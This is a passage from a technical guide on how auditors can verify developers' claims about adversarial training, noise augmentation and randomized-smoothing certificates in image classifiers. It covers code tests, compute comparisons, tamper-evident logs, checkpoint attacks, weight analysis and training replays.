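 6              g = gradient of loss(model(scale(x_adv)), y) w.r.t. x_adv
 7              x_adv = x_adv + alpha * sign(g)
 8              x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - eps, x + eps)
 9              x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
10          x_train = x_adv
11      update weights to lower loss(model(scale(x_train)), y)
```

Most faults in such code are honest mistakes, and the auditor can find them by running the developer's real training function on one batch. The basic technique is to capture the images that enter the loss in line 11 and subtract the original images as they were after any random cropping and flipping.

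**Do the altered images reach the loss?** Line 10 passes them on. If that line is missing, the code still attacks every batch and takes the extra time, but the network trains on unaltered images and the captured differences are all zero.

**Is ε in the right units?** Lines 4 and 8 apply ε before scaling. If the code scales the images first, an ε of 8/255 allows changes of only two brightness levels, because each unit after scaling equals 0.25 units before it. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the same ε allows changes of at most 0.03 levels. The settings would list the same ε in all these cases, so the auditor should convert the captured differences to brightness levels and check that the largest is 8.

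The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), avoids the first of these mistakes by putting the scaling inside the classifier. The user still has to state the valid pixel range and choose an ε that fits it.

The auditor can count how many images the code alters in the captured batch. If the code attacks only every tenth batch, the count has to cover several batches. By default, ART's adversarial trainer replaces half of the images in each batch. This resembles the original half-and-half method of Goodfellow and colleagues, but it is weaker than the PGD training in the pseudocode.

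**Which network does the attack target?** Line 6 must use the current weights. ART also accepts attacks on a different network, but then the altered images don't adapt as training proceeds. The auditor tests this by running the attack with the same random seed before and after a large change to the weights. The altered images should differ.

**Are the labels correct?** Line 11 needs the original labels. The formula that Nicolae and colleagues print for ART instead pairs each altered image with the class that the attacked network predicts for it, which would train the network to repeat its mistakes if implemented literally. This may only be an error in the document, but it is a good reason to compare the labels in the captured batch with those in the dataset.

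The remaining checks are simpler. The table assumes a budget of 8 brightness levels, steps of 2 levels and K = 10.

| Line | Possible fault | One-batch test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The attack starts from the unaltered image | Set K to 0 and run the batch twice. Away from pure black and white, changes should spread evenly between −8 and 8 levels and differ between the runs |
| 6 | Low-precision arithmetic rounds tiny gradients to zero | Count the pixel values with a gradient of exactly zero. There should be few |
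| 7 | A wrong sign makes the images easier to classify | Compare the average loss on the altered and original images. It should be higher on the altered ones |
| 8 | The projection is missing, or uses the previous altered image as its centre | Look for changes larger than 8 levels. Without a correct projection, they could reach 28 |
| 9 | The code allows impossible pixel values | Check that all values lie between 0 and 1 |

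The step size can also be too small for the budget. *Training and evaluating networks via command line*, a guide in the documentation for robustness, another open-source library, gives an example with an l2 budget of 3.0 and seven steps of 0.5. These steps can move an image by up to 3.5, which is enough to use the whole budget. If someone typed 0.1 instead of 0.5, the attack could move an image by only 0.7 from its starting point, but the settings would still list a budget of 3.0. An auditor could find the mistake by measuring the l2 lengths of the captured differences.

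### Settings that disable the step

The code can be correct and still not perform the defence, because line 3 depends on a setting. In the robustness library, `--adv-train 0` selects ordinary training and `--adv-train 1` selects adversarial training. Other settings can have the same effect less visibly:

- `--eps 0` allows no change to the image.
- `--attack-steps 0` or `--attack-lr 0` (the step size) leaves the attack unable to search.
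- `--custom-eps-multiplier` multiplies the budget by a number that changes during training. A schedule that starts at zero and rises is a reasonable warm-up. One that stays at zero turns the whole run into ordinary training.

A value can come from the command line, a configuration file or a default, so the auditor needs the values that the run used. The robustness library saves these in a metadata table for each run. The one-batch tests should use the same values, including the multiplier for several epochs.

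Signs of an attack in the records can come from evaluation alone, so they don't prove adversarial training. With `--adv-train 0 --adv-eval 1`, the library trains the network without attacked images but regularly measures its robust accuracy. The records then still contain a budget, a number of attack steps and a column of robust accuracies.

### Reading a noise-augmentation step

Noise augmentation needs much less code:

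```
1  for x, y in training_batches:
2      noise = sigma * gaussian(shape of x)
3      x_noisy = x + noise
4      update weights to lower loss(model(scale(x_noisy)), y)
```

The auditor again captures the images used to compute the loss and subtracts the originals. If the noise has a σ of 0.5, the differences should have a mean near zero and a standard deviation near 0.5, or about 127 brightness levels. A batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images contains 393,216 pixel values, enough to measure σ with a standard error of about 0.1%. A standard deviation of 0.125 would suggest that the code added the noise after scaling the images.

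Line 2 should draw new noise for every image and every batch. If the code resets the random seed at the start of each batch, all batches get the same noise. If the noise has the shape of a single image, every image in a batch gets the same pattern. The auditor can detect both mistakes by comparing the noise on two images in one batch, then on the same image in two epochs, since the patterns should be unrelated in each comparison.

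ART's Gaussian augmentation adds noisy copies to the dataset and keeps the originals. If the developer creates these copies once before training, the network trains on the same noise in every epoch, along with many clean images. This is legitimate augmentation, but it differs from Cohen and colleagues' method.

Some code also clips noisy pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, this changes about a third of the values in a mid-grey area, so the measured standard deviation will be lower than σ. A smoothing certificate remains valid if the deployed system also clips after adding the noise, because the clipping then counts as part of the base classifier. If only the training code or only the deployed system clips, the network has to classify images unlike those it trained on, and accuracy may fall.

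### Checking which data each ensemble member used

A certificate against poisoning depends on how the developer divided the data among the models, so the auditor has to check the data assigned to every model. One wrongly configured model is enough to make some certificates too large.

For fixed partitions, the lists of training examples for the 51 models should together contain each example exactly once. With 50,000 examples, the lists should have about 980 examples each, with a standard deviation of about 31. The auditor can also insert one new example and run the assignment code again, which should change only one list. If the code assigns examples by their position in a file, an insertion near the beginning shifts all later examples and changes almost every list.

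A poisoned example can affect other parts in ways the lists don't show. If the developer calculates the averages for `scale` from the full dataset, every example slightly affects every model. CutMix can also paste pieces of images from one part into another if it draws them from the full dataset. Both are easy to overlook because they are harmless in ordinary training. To catch them, the auditor can change one example and check that the batches the other 50 models receive stay exactly the same.

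For bagging, the lists should look like independent random draws. If there are 1,000 bags of 500 examples, drawn from 50,000 with replacement, each example should appear about ten times across all the bags, and each bag should contain two or three repeated examples on average. If no bag contains a repeat, the code draws without replacement, which needs a different calculation. If all the bags are identical, the programmer probably gave every model the same random seed. The models would then tend to make the same predictions for a reason unrelated to robustness, and the certificates would be far too large.

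In the RAB method of Weber and colleagues, the Gaussian noise added to the training images must stay the same throughout training, unlike in noise augmentation, because each model trains on one randomized version of the dataset. If the code draws fresh noise in each of ten epochs, the model trains on ten noisy copies of every poisoned image, and the total l2 length of the attacker's change is √10, or about 3.2, times as large. A certificate that doesn't account for this overstates the protection by the same factor.

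### Reading the serving code

The vote in randomized smoothing happens when the system answers a query, so an auditor can't confirm it from the training code. In ART, smoothing is a separate wrapper around a classifier. A developer who loads the classifier without the wrapper gets an ordinary network that still returns answers. ART's other input transformations have separate settings for training (`apply_fit`) and prediction (`apply_predict`), and a developer can enable one without the other.

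The simplest test is to send one query and count the noisy copies that reach the network. If the developer claims a vote over 100 copies, there should be 100, all with different noise. The standard deviation of that noise should match the σ in the certificate.

The auditor can also test the whole calculation by temporarily replacing the network with a simple rule whose correct radius is known, such as "answer A if the first pixel value is below 0.7, otherwise B". The rule should undo any scaling so that it reads the pixel value in its original units. For an image whose first pixel is 0.3, the boundary is flat and exactly 0.4 away. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the code should certify a radius of about 0.39, slightly below the true distance because of the confidence bound.

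If the code adds the noise after scaling, the noise is only a quarter as strong in the original units. A then wins almost every vote, but the formula still multiplies by 0.5, so the same test gives a radius of about 1.55, nearly four times the true distance. Such a system could pass every accuracy test, because weaker noise makes images easier to classify.

### Comparing the claim with time and compute

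An auditor can check a claim of ten-step PGD training against the run's duration, because such training needs 11 times as many passes as ordinary training. The multiple falls to six if the code attacks only half of the images in each batch, and to an average of two if it attacks only every tenth batch.

The time per step won't grow by exactly these factors. Suppose an ordinary training step takes 0.10 seconds, with 0.02 spent loading data and 0.08 running the network. Ten attack steps raise the network time to 0.88 seconds and the total to 0.90, which is nine times as long. Code can also skip the weight gradients during the attack, which saves roughly a third of the work in each attack pass and could bring the ratio below eight.

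The auditor should therefore measure the ratio by running the developer's code for 100 steps with the attack and 100 without it on the same type of hardware. With the figures above, 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 would take about 20 hours with the attack and two hours without it. A log spanning three hours would contradict the claim, unless the developer used faster or more hardware.

Time per training step is a better guide than total time to how many passes each step used. In the comparison by Wong and colleagues, seven-step PGD training took 5.5 times as long as single-step training, although it needs only four times as many passes per training step. Differences in the number of epochs or other overheads can cause such gaps.

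A run that is too short is strong evidence against the claim. A long run supports the claim only weakly, because the hardware may have been slow or busy with other work, and code without line 10 would also take the full time. The comparison doesn't help with noise augmentation, because drawing random numbers adds almost no time to a step.

Records from outside the training software are more useful because the developer can't easily edit them. A cloud provider's invoices, for instance, show how many processors the developer rented and for how long. Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that at least one AI laboratory measure in great detail the computing power used in a single project and report whether others could adopt the method. Annex IV of the AI Act requires developers to document their computing resources, so an assessor under the Act could make a rough version of this comparison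 without seeing the code.

### What a tamper-evident log can prove

The robustness library records the settings, the results during training and the checkpoints of each run. By default, it keeps only the best and the last checkpoint, so an auditor who wants more has to ask before training begins. The library can also resume training from an earlier checkpoint. The new run's records may then cover only the last few epochs, in which case the auditor also needs the records of every earlier run in the sequence.

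A developer could edit such files afterwards, but a hash chain makes edits detectable. For each log entry, the software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the entry changes, and includes it in the next entry. Editing an old entry therefore breaks the chain, unless the developer recomputes every later hash. To guard against this, the developer can send the auditor the latest hash every day during training. The log should also contain hashes of the code and settings, so that the auditor can confirm that the one-batch tests used the versions named in the log.

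Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, combined a hash chain with a replay check for networks that learn simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole. The check repeats the recorded actions in the simulator and compares the results with the log. Liu notes that this verifies the record but doesn't recover the weights over time, the gradients or the state of the random-number generator. It also can't show that whoever made the record was honest. The experiments were small, but this last limit applies to any log that the developer's own software writes, because a hash chain protects entries from later changes whether or not they were true when written.

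An accurate training log does not prove that the released network came from the logged run. A developer could train one network with PGD and another without it, keep an unaltered log of the first run, and release the second network because its clean accuracy is higher. The code would still pass every one-batch test, the settings would be right and the compute records would match. If the log contains a hash of the final weights, the auditor can detect a simple swap by comparing it with a hash of the released file. But the developer's software computes the logged hash, and it could have computed it from the second network's file.

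Training the model again and comparing the weights also can't settle whether the released model came from the code and data provided. Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that training with identical code and data can produce different weights each time, and that repeating a large run is very expensive. They conclude that publishing the code and data doesn't prove that a model came from them. Similarly, an unaltered log can show what the developer recorded at the time, but not that the recorded procedure produced the released model.

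## What can an auditor confirm by testing the checkpoints?

An auditor who tests the checkpoints can measure how well a model resists attacks and recompute its smoothing certificates without relying on the developer's logs. Both tests give direct evidence about a property claim. They can also cast doubt on a process claim, but they can't prove or disprove it, because a network can become robust without the claimed step or remain fragile after it.

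The auditor needs the weights, the code that runs the network and labelled test images. Some of the images should be new to the developer, who could have tuned the model to a public test set.

### Attacks on successive checkpoints

To test a claim of adversarial training, the auditor can take these steps:

1. **Train a control.** The control has the same architecture and training data as the released model but gets ordinary training. This is cheap compared with adversarial training.
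2. **Attack both networks at several budgets**, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels. AutoAttack is a good start, but the auditor should add an attack designed for this particular model.
3. **Repeat the attacks on successive checkpoints** to see when the robustness appeared and whether it lasted.
4. **Raise the budget to 128 levels.** The attack can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If it doesn't, the attack is failing, often because of gradient masking, and the results at smaller budgets are probably too high.

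The difference from the control should be large. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared 71 robust models from RobustBench with models of the same architectures after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the robust models averaged 86.9% accuracy on clean images and 56.7% under attack. The ordinary models had 92.2% accuracy on clean images, but ordinary training typically leaves a network with no accuracy under attack. A test on 1,000 images can easily tell the two groups apart, because its margin of error is about three percentage points.

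The Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Training Evaluation*, a short guide to such tests, recommends including attacks that the developer didn't use in training, because a model may have adapted only to the training attack. It also recommends measuring the loss of clean accuracy, which the auditor can do by comparing the model with the control.

The results over several checkpoints can point to different explanations:

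| Accuracy under attack | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Far above the control's, with a steeper fall beyond the declared budget | Adversarial training or another effective defence |
| As low as the control's at every checkpoint | No adversarial training, or a training attack too weak to matter |
| High at one checkpoint and near zero at a later one | Catastrophic overfitting, or a final stage of ordinary training |
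| Slowly declining on test images while it rises on training images | Robust overfitting |
| Near zero until the last few checkpoints | Adversarial training only at the end of the run |

If the developer kept only the final checkpoint, the auditor can't see the last three patterns.

### Accuracy at different noise levels

For noise augmentation, the auditor adds Gaussian noise to the test images, raises σ in steps from 0 to about 1, and plots the network's accuracy at each level. A network trained with σ = 0.5 should still recognise many images at that level, while the control should fail at a much lower σ. The difference should be easy to see, as it was in the CIFAR-10 tests by Lin and colleagues.

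It is harder to tell whether the developer used the declared noise level or a lower one. The auditor can train reference networks at, say, σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 and see which network's accuracy curve the released model follows. Looking for a flat curve wouldn't work, because accuracy falls as σ rises even for networks trained to handle noise. Training the reference networks takes little more effort than training the ordinary control.

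If the curve drops well before the declared σ, that is good evidence against the claim. A matching curve is weaker evidence for it, because the developer could have made the network tolerant of noise in another way, such as by training it on many kinds of distorted images.

### Recomputing smoothing certificates

The auditor can rerun Cohen and colleagues' sampling procedure on the same images with new random numbers. This works no matter how the developer trained the network.

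The recomputed radii won't match the developer's exactly. In the earlier example with a certified radius of 0.64, two honest runs should rarely differ by more than 0.01. The difference can reach a few hundredths when the vote is nearly unanimous. If the developer's radii are consistently larger than the auditor's, the developer may have repeated the procedure and kept the best results, or used weaker noise than the formula assumes.

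The auditor should draw the random numbers after receiving the weights. A developer who knew them in advance could train the network on the exact noisy copies used in the test, and the sample would be weak evidence of how the network behaves under other noise.

The auditor should also run the network in separate code. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, point out that the theorem requires each answer to be independent of earlier inputs and answers. Their example is a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards, so every certificate from those first million calls would look valid.

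### How rounding can make a certificate false

Voráček and Hein also found a problem that new random numbers don't solve. The smoothing theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round the result of each addition.

Suppose a pixel has the value 210/255, or about 0.82. When the code adds noise to it and rounds the sum, only some of the numbers that the computer can store are possible results. A classifier can check whether a noisy value x is one of them. It subtracts 210/255 from x, adds it back, and sees whether it gets exactly x again:

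answer 1 if (x − 210/255) + 210/255 = x, otherwise answer 0

This check succeeds almost always for noisy copies of the value 210/255, but only about 46% of the time for noisy copies of a black pixel (value 0). The smoothed classifier therefore outputs 1 for 210/255 and 0 for the black pixel. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the usual calculation gives 210/255 a certified radius of 1.9, and even the cruder confidence bound that Voráček and Hein use for their demonstration gives 1.26. Both certificates are false, because the black pixel is only 0.82 away.

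The theorem fails here because it relies on the noisy copies of two similar inputs coming from almost the same region, and in floating-point arithmetic the copies can carry traces of the input they came from. These traces add up over a whole image. For most pixel values, Voráček and Hein found a second value, at most two brightness levels away, for which a noisy copy of the first had less than a 99% chance of also being a possible copy of the second. If this holds for 1,536 values, half of those in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance for the whole image is below 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about two in ten million. In principle, a network could then tell apart nearly all the noisy copies of the two images.

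A dishonest developer could exploit this. Voráček and Hein construct a classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 images into two groups and has a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, even though every one of these images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The classifier works by recognising the test images, so the developer has to know them in advance. The developer could use an ordinary network for all other inputs, and the system would seem to work normally. An auditor who recomputed the certificates on the same images with new noise would get the same false results.

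### The repair

Voráček and Hein repair the procedure by avoiding the inexact addition:

1. They express pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and round every noisy value to a whole number within a wider range. The rounding counts as the first step of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies.
2. Each noisy value now has a limited number of possible results. They compute the probability of each one with software that can work to any precision.
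3. They draw a random 64-bit integer and look up which result it stands for. The code never adds a rounded Gaussian number to a pixel.

Even for 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the chance that this lookup returns any wrong value is below 0.000004. In the one-pixel example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, less than the true distance of 0.82.

The repair hardly affects the results for networks that were not built to deceive. In tests on 500 CIFAR-10 images at four noise levels, certified accuracy was always within 0.4 percentage points of the standard procedure's. Accidental errors of this kind therefore seem to be rare, and the main risk is deliberate fraud.

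Drawing new noise for every image raised the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 31.7 seconds. For ImageNet, with 10,000 copies, it rose from 8.7 to 129 seconds. If the auditor draws the noise once and reuses it for all images, it adds almost no time. Each certificate is still valid, but one unlucky draw can then affect many images.

An auditor should use both the repaired procedure and new images. The repair removes the known way of faking certificates, and new images show whether the certified accuracy holds beyond the images the developer chose to report.

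### Gradients and distortion ratios

Some measurements that take less compute give secondary signs of adversarial training. One is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, displayed as a picture. It usually looks like random speckle for an ordinary image classifier, but often traces the outline of the object for an adversarially trained one, because training has made the network rely less on fine patterns that a small change can reverse. A visible outline is only a reason to investigate further, since the auditor has to judge it by eye and noise augmentation can produce similar pictures.

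Another sign is the gap between white-box and black-box attacks. In *ROBIC*, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) tested 16 ImageNet classifiers with one attack of each type. For each attack, they calculated the half-distortion, the size of change that halves a model's accuracy. They measured size as the root mean square change per pixel value, in brightness levels.

According to their text, the black-box half-distortion is on average about 20 times the white-box one, but only 4 and 10 times for the two adversarially trained models. Their table gives a less tidy picture:

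| Model | White-box half-distortion | Black-box half-distortion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary (torchvision version) | 0.10 | 2.77 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 2.56 | 9.88 | 4 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary | 0.17 | 3.56 | 21 |
| EfficientNet, AdvProp | 0.31 | 4.35 | 14 |
| EfficientNet, Noisy Student | 0.19 | 2.37 | 12 |
| AlexNet | 0.19 | 2.17 | 11 |

AdvProp is a form of adversarial training meant to improve ordinary image recognition. Its ratio, calculated from the figures in the table, is 14 rather than 10. AlexNet and Noisy Student have lower ratios even though neither used adversarial training, so a threshold high enough to flag AdvProp would also flag them.

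The ratio adds little to a direct measurement of robustness, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 stands out on both. Its ratio is 4, and its white-box half-distortion is about 26 times that of the ordinary network. RoBIC also requires a deterministic network, so it can't test a smoothed classifier.

### Inferring the training method from the weights

An auditor might detect a training method without running any attacks if the method leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes a general way to test whether a network has a certain property. The auditor trains many networks with the property and many without it, extracts features from each, and trains a meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart. The auditor then applies the meta-classifier to the network in question.

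Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, showed that weights contain a lot of information about training. They trained 16,000 small image classifiers with random combinations of settings. In a group with a fixed architecture, their meta-classifiers could predict five of the six settings tested, including the optimizer and the dataset, with fairly high accuracy, but batch size was hard to recover. Simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean and variance of its weights, often worked nearly as well as the full set of weights. Adversarial training was not among the settings they varied.

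The closest parallel is detecting differentially private training, which adds noise to the weight updates. Jiménez López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Infer the Presence of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning Models*, trained 160,000 small networks, half of them with this method. They then trained meta-classifiers to tell the two groups apart using simple statistics from all layers. Accuracy was above 99% on networks with the same architecture and dataset as the meta-classifiers' training examples. It fell to between 71% and 85%, compared with 50% for random guessing, when the meta-classifiers were trained on fully connected networks and tested on convolutional ones.

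An accuracy of 80% is too low for an audit. Suppose 100 developers claim to have used a method and ten of them are lying. A test that is right 80% of the time for both groups would flag eight of the ten liars and 18 of the 90 honest developers, so most of the developers flagged would be honest.

There appears to be no published meta-classifier that detects adversarial training from weights. The closest work is a comparison by Gavrikov and Keuper, who found that 3 × 3 filters (small grids of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image) were more varied and less often close to zero in robust models. The first layer differed most clearly. In almost all the robust models, many of its filters only added up the colour channels, which may help the network cut off small changes. Mądry and colleagues had also seen the first layer of an adversarially trained network shrink to a few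 filters that cut off small changes.

However, the difference between robust and ordinary filters was much smaller on harder datasets. On a scale where zero means identical distributions, it was 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest this is partly because the ImageNet models had fewer filters and were less robust. They also left out the first layer of the ImageNet models, which uses larger filters. Even so, a meta-classifier that works for CIFAR-10 models could well fail on models trained on larger photographs.

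Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training makes weights sparser, meaning that more of them are close to zero. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that it does, and *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) derives the same effect for single-layer networks. Gavrikov and Keuper found less sparsity, but they counted whole filters rather than single weights, and their networks were much larger. All these findings could be correct, in which case sparsity would be evidence of adversarial training in some networks and evidence against it in others.

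Developers can also produce such patterns directly. The 2019 study imitated adversarial training by rewarding sparse weights and weight matrices with a simple (low-rank) structure. *Parseval Networks* (2017) describes a training method that makes the rows of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular to one another. Gavrikov and Keuper found that filters in robust models are also closer to perpendicular, so a network can show this pattern without having trained on any attacked images.

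Newer methods can analyse the weights of larger networks. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mix of data used to fine-tune a language model by comparing its weights before and after. For BERT, the best version's estimates of each category's share were off by about five percentage points on average, but the method doesn't identify how the developer trained the model. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) predicts robustness and detects backdoors from the weights of networks with up to 86 million parameters. These are properties of the model, which an auditor can measure more directly by attacking it.

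The main obstacle to a test for adversarial training may be the compute needed to produce example networks. Jiménez López and colleagues needed tens of thousands of networks for each architecture, and adversarial training would take several times as much compute per network. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) suggests a partial solution, a method that learns from arbitrary models on Hugging Face instead of a purpose-built collection. But a meta-classifier would still need reliable labels showing which of those models were adversarially trained.

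### Robust models without the step, and fragile models with it

Attacking a checkpoint shows how robust the model is, which determines its column in the table below. A claim about the training process concerns the model's row.

| | Robust | Not robust |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer carried out the step** | PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues: 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack | Single-step CIFAR-10 network of Wong and colleagues after catastrophic overfitting: 0.0% under PGD |
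| **The developer did not carry it out** | Denoiser with an untouched ImageNet classifier, tested by Sun and colleagues: 64.4% certified at l2 radius 0.5 | Ordinary ResNet-50 in RoBIC: half-distortion of 0.10 |

Some models are both adversarially trained and robust, some are only one of these, and some are neither. AdvProp is a milder example of a model that was adversarially trained but is hardly robust. It withstands changes nearly twice as large as the ordinary EfficientNet does, but only about an eighth as large as the adversarially trained ResNet-50 does.

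A robust result therefore supports the property claim at the tested budgets, but it doesn't show how the developer achieved the robustness. The developer may even have downloaded the weights. *FBI* (2022) presents a method that uses a model's answers to ordinary images to identify which of a set of known models is behind a query interface, and it can often recognise a modified version. An auditor could use this method to compare the developer's model with public robust models, or to check that the deployed model is the one in the tested checkpoint.

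A poor result is stronger evidence against some process claims than others. Catastrophic overfitting happens mostly in single-step training, so a developer could have used that method as claimed and still have a fragile model. But if a developer claims ten-step PGD training with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and the model has no robust accuracy at that budget, the auditor has good reason to suspect that the adversarial training didn't run, that the code was faulty, or that the checkpoint comes from a different run. The auditor can't distinguish these explanations with the test alone, so the next step is to examine the code and logs.

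### Denoisers and later fine-tuning

Denoisers weaken the signs further. Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, so neither a meta-classifier nor a picture of the classifier's gradients would reveal the defence. The classifier would also perform poorly on noisy images when tested alone, but well with the denoiser in front. An auditor who tested only the complete system might therefore wrongly conclude that the developer had used noise augmentation. To avoid this mistake, the auditor should plot accuracy against σ both with and without the denoiser. Recomputed certificates remain valid evidence with either method, as long as they cover the whole system.

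Fine-tuning can remove the signs of an earlier training step. If a developer trains a network with PGD and then adapts it to a new task using only clean images, nothing in the second stage preserves the robustness. The final model may then fail the attacks even though the developer's claim is true. The patterns in the weights may fade too. Eilertsen and colleagues found that traces of a network's starting weights became harder to detect as training continued, especially in the first and last layers. This is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, but Gavrikov and Keuper found the clearest sign of adversarial training in the first layer as well.

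Fine-tuning can also produce the signs of adversarial training late in a network's training. In the 2019 study of sparse weights, the researchers started with ordinary networks and fine-tuned them on attacked images. An auditor who tests only the final checkpoint might not be able to tell such a network from one trained on attacked images from the start. A developer who claims to have used adversarial training should therefore state which stage of training the claim covers, and the auditor should test the checkpoints from before and after that stage.

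## Can rerunning parts of the training prove that the step was applied?

An auditor with enough saved checkpoints can rerun part of the training from one checkpoint and see whether it produces the next. A match is strong evidence that the developer applied the recorded step in that part of the run, which a log alone can't provide. Auditors can usually check only a sample of the run, so a match doesn't prove that the step was applied throughout. It also doesn't support a claim about the network's properties, such as robustness, because an exact replay of a run with catastrophic overfitting produces the same fragile network.

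### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced the method that most replay schemes build on. They wanted developers to be able to prove that they had trained a model themselves, for example in a dispute over a stolen one. During training, the developer saves:

- the weights at regular intervals
- the list of examples in each batch, in order
- hashes of those examples, so that nobody can swap the data later
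- the settings at each step, such as the learning rate

The auditor first tests whether the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution the developer named. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own record. The auditor then picks some segments, meaning stretches of training between two saved checkpoints. For each segment, the auditor loads the first checkpoint, reruns the steps with the recorded batches and settings, and measures the distance between the result and the second checkpoint. The segment passes if the distance is below a tolerance δ.

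The tolerance is necessary because reruns rarely produce exactly the same weights. Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and expressed the l2 distance between the original and the rerun as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained networks. It was about 0.1% after one step and 95.5% after all 200 epochs, even though the rerun used the same starting weights and data order. Over segments of about one epoch, the distance stayed well below 95.5%, and many developers already save a checkpoint every epoch.

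Jia and colleagues check the segments with the largest weight changes, because they expect errors in a false record to be easiest to detect there. Leaving out a defence may not cause a large weight change, so an auditor checking for that omission should also choose segments at random.

### What a checkpoint must contain

A replay needs more than the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, list what a checkpoint must contain for the fine-tuning of a language model: the optimizer's running averages and step counters, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the dataset. The two defences add further requirements:

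- **Random numbers.** The auditor needs the seeds for the noise on each image, for the random start of each attack, and for any cropping and flipping.
- **Attack settings.** The budget, the step size and the number of attack steps can all change during training, so the record has to give their values for each segment.
- **Normalization statistics.** Many image classifiers keep running averages of their internal values. If the attack runs the network in evaluation mode, the gradients depend on these averages, and a replay without them produces different altered images.

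A seed isn't always enough to reproduce the noise. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that PyTorch's standard function for Gaussian random numbers could return different numbers for the same seed when the input was long. Code for noise augmentation often uses the same function. To avoid the problem, the developer can use a counter-based generator, whose output depends only on the seed, or store the noise. Storing it would take about 1.6 MB for each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, or 123 GB for 200 epochs.

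### Replaying with and without the step

The published schemes ask whether a segment as a whole matches its record. To find out about one step, an auditor could replay the segment twice, once with the step and once without it. This two-way test is a proposal that follows from the published methods, and there appear to be no experiments on it yet. It would work as follows:

1. Load the full saved state at the start of the segment. Let W be the developer's weights at the end of it.
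2. Replay the segment with the step to get the weights W₁.
3. Replay it from the same state without the step to get W₀. The batches, cropping and flipping stay the same, but the network trains on unaltered images.
4. Repeat the replay with the step several times, on different hardware if possible. Let h be the largest distance between any two of the results.
5. Compare the distances ‖W − W₁‖ and ‖W − W₀‖ with each other and with h.

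| Distance from W to the replay with the step | Distance from W to the replay without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Within h | Far above h | The step ran as recorded |
| Far above h | Within h | The step didn't run |
| Far above h | Far above h | Different data, settings or random numbers, or a weaker version of the step |
| Within h | Within h | The segment can't settle the question, for example because the learning rate was almost zero |

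Suppose h is 0.03. If W is 0.02 from the replay with the step and 0.60 from the one without it, the evidence clearly favours the developer. If the distances are 0.45 and 0.50, W is still nearer to the replay with the step, but both distances are far larger than h, so neither replay reproduces it. The auditor could then try other versions of the step, such as one attack step instead of ten, half the budget, or an attack on every second batch.

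Rerunning short segments should show most clearly whether the step was applied, because training on altered images changes the gradient from the first batch on, while rounding differences start out tiny and grow.

The auditor should measure h with the attack switched on, because PGD can magnify rounding differences. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so if rounding turns a gradient of +0.000000001 into −0.000000001, an attack step of two brightness levels moves that pixel down instead of up. A tolerance based on ordinary training could therefore be too strict for an honest developer to meet.

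If the developer didn't save the noise seeds, the auditor can still replay a segment several times with new noise. The results will then differ by more than hardware variation alone would cause, so h will be larger and the test weaker.

### How many segments to check

Suppose the developer left out the step in a share f of the segments, and the auditor checks k segments at random. The chance of finding at least one of the affected segments is

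1 − (1 − f)^k

If f is 10%, rerunning 22 segments gives about a 90% chance of detection. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for segments that a developer has made up, and the formula roughly matched the detection rates in the paper's experiments.

| Share of segments without the step | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 |
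| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

These numbers hold for runs with many segments. If a run has only 200 segments and two of them lack the step, the auditor needs to check 155, instead of 299, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a developer who often skipped the step, but it works poorly if the developer rarely skipped it.

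A few missing segments may not matter early in the run, but they could at the end, because a final stage of ordinary training can remove robustness. The auditor should always check the last few segments as well as the randomly chosen ones.

Checking more segments also raises the chance of rejecting an honest developer. If each segment from an honest developer has a 0.5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% with 22 segments and 78% with 299. An auditor should therefore repeat a failed replay, preferably on the developer's type of hardware, before drawing a conclusion.

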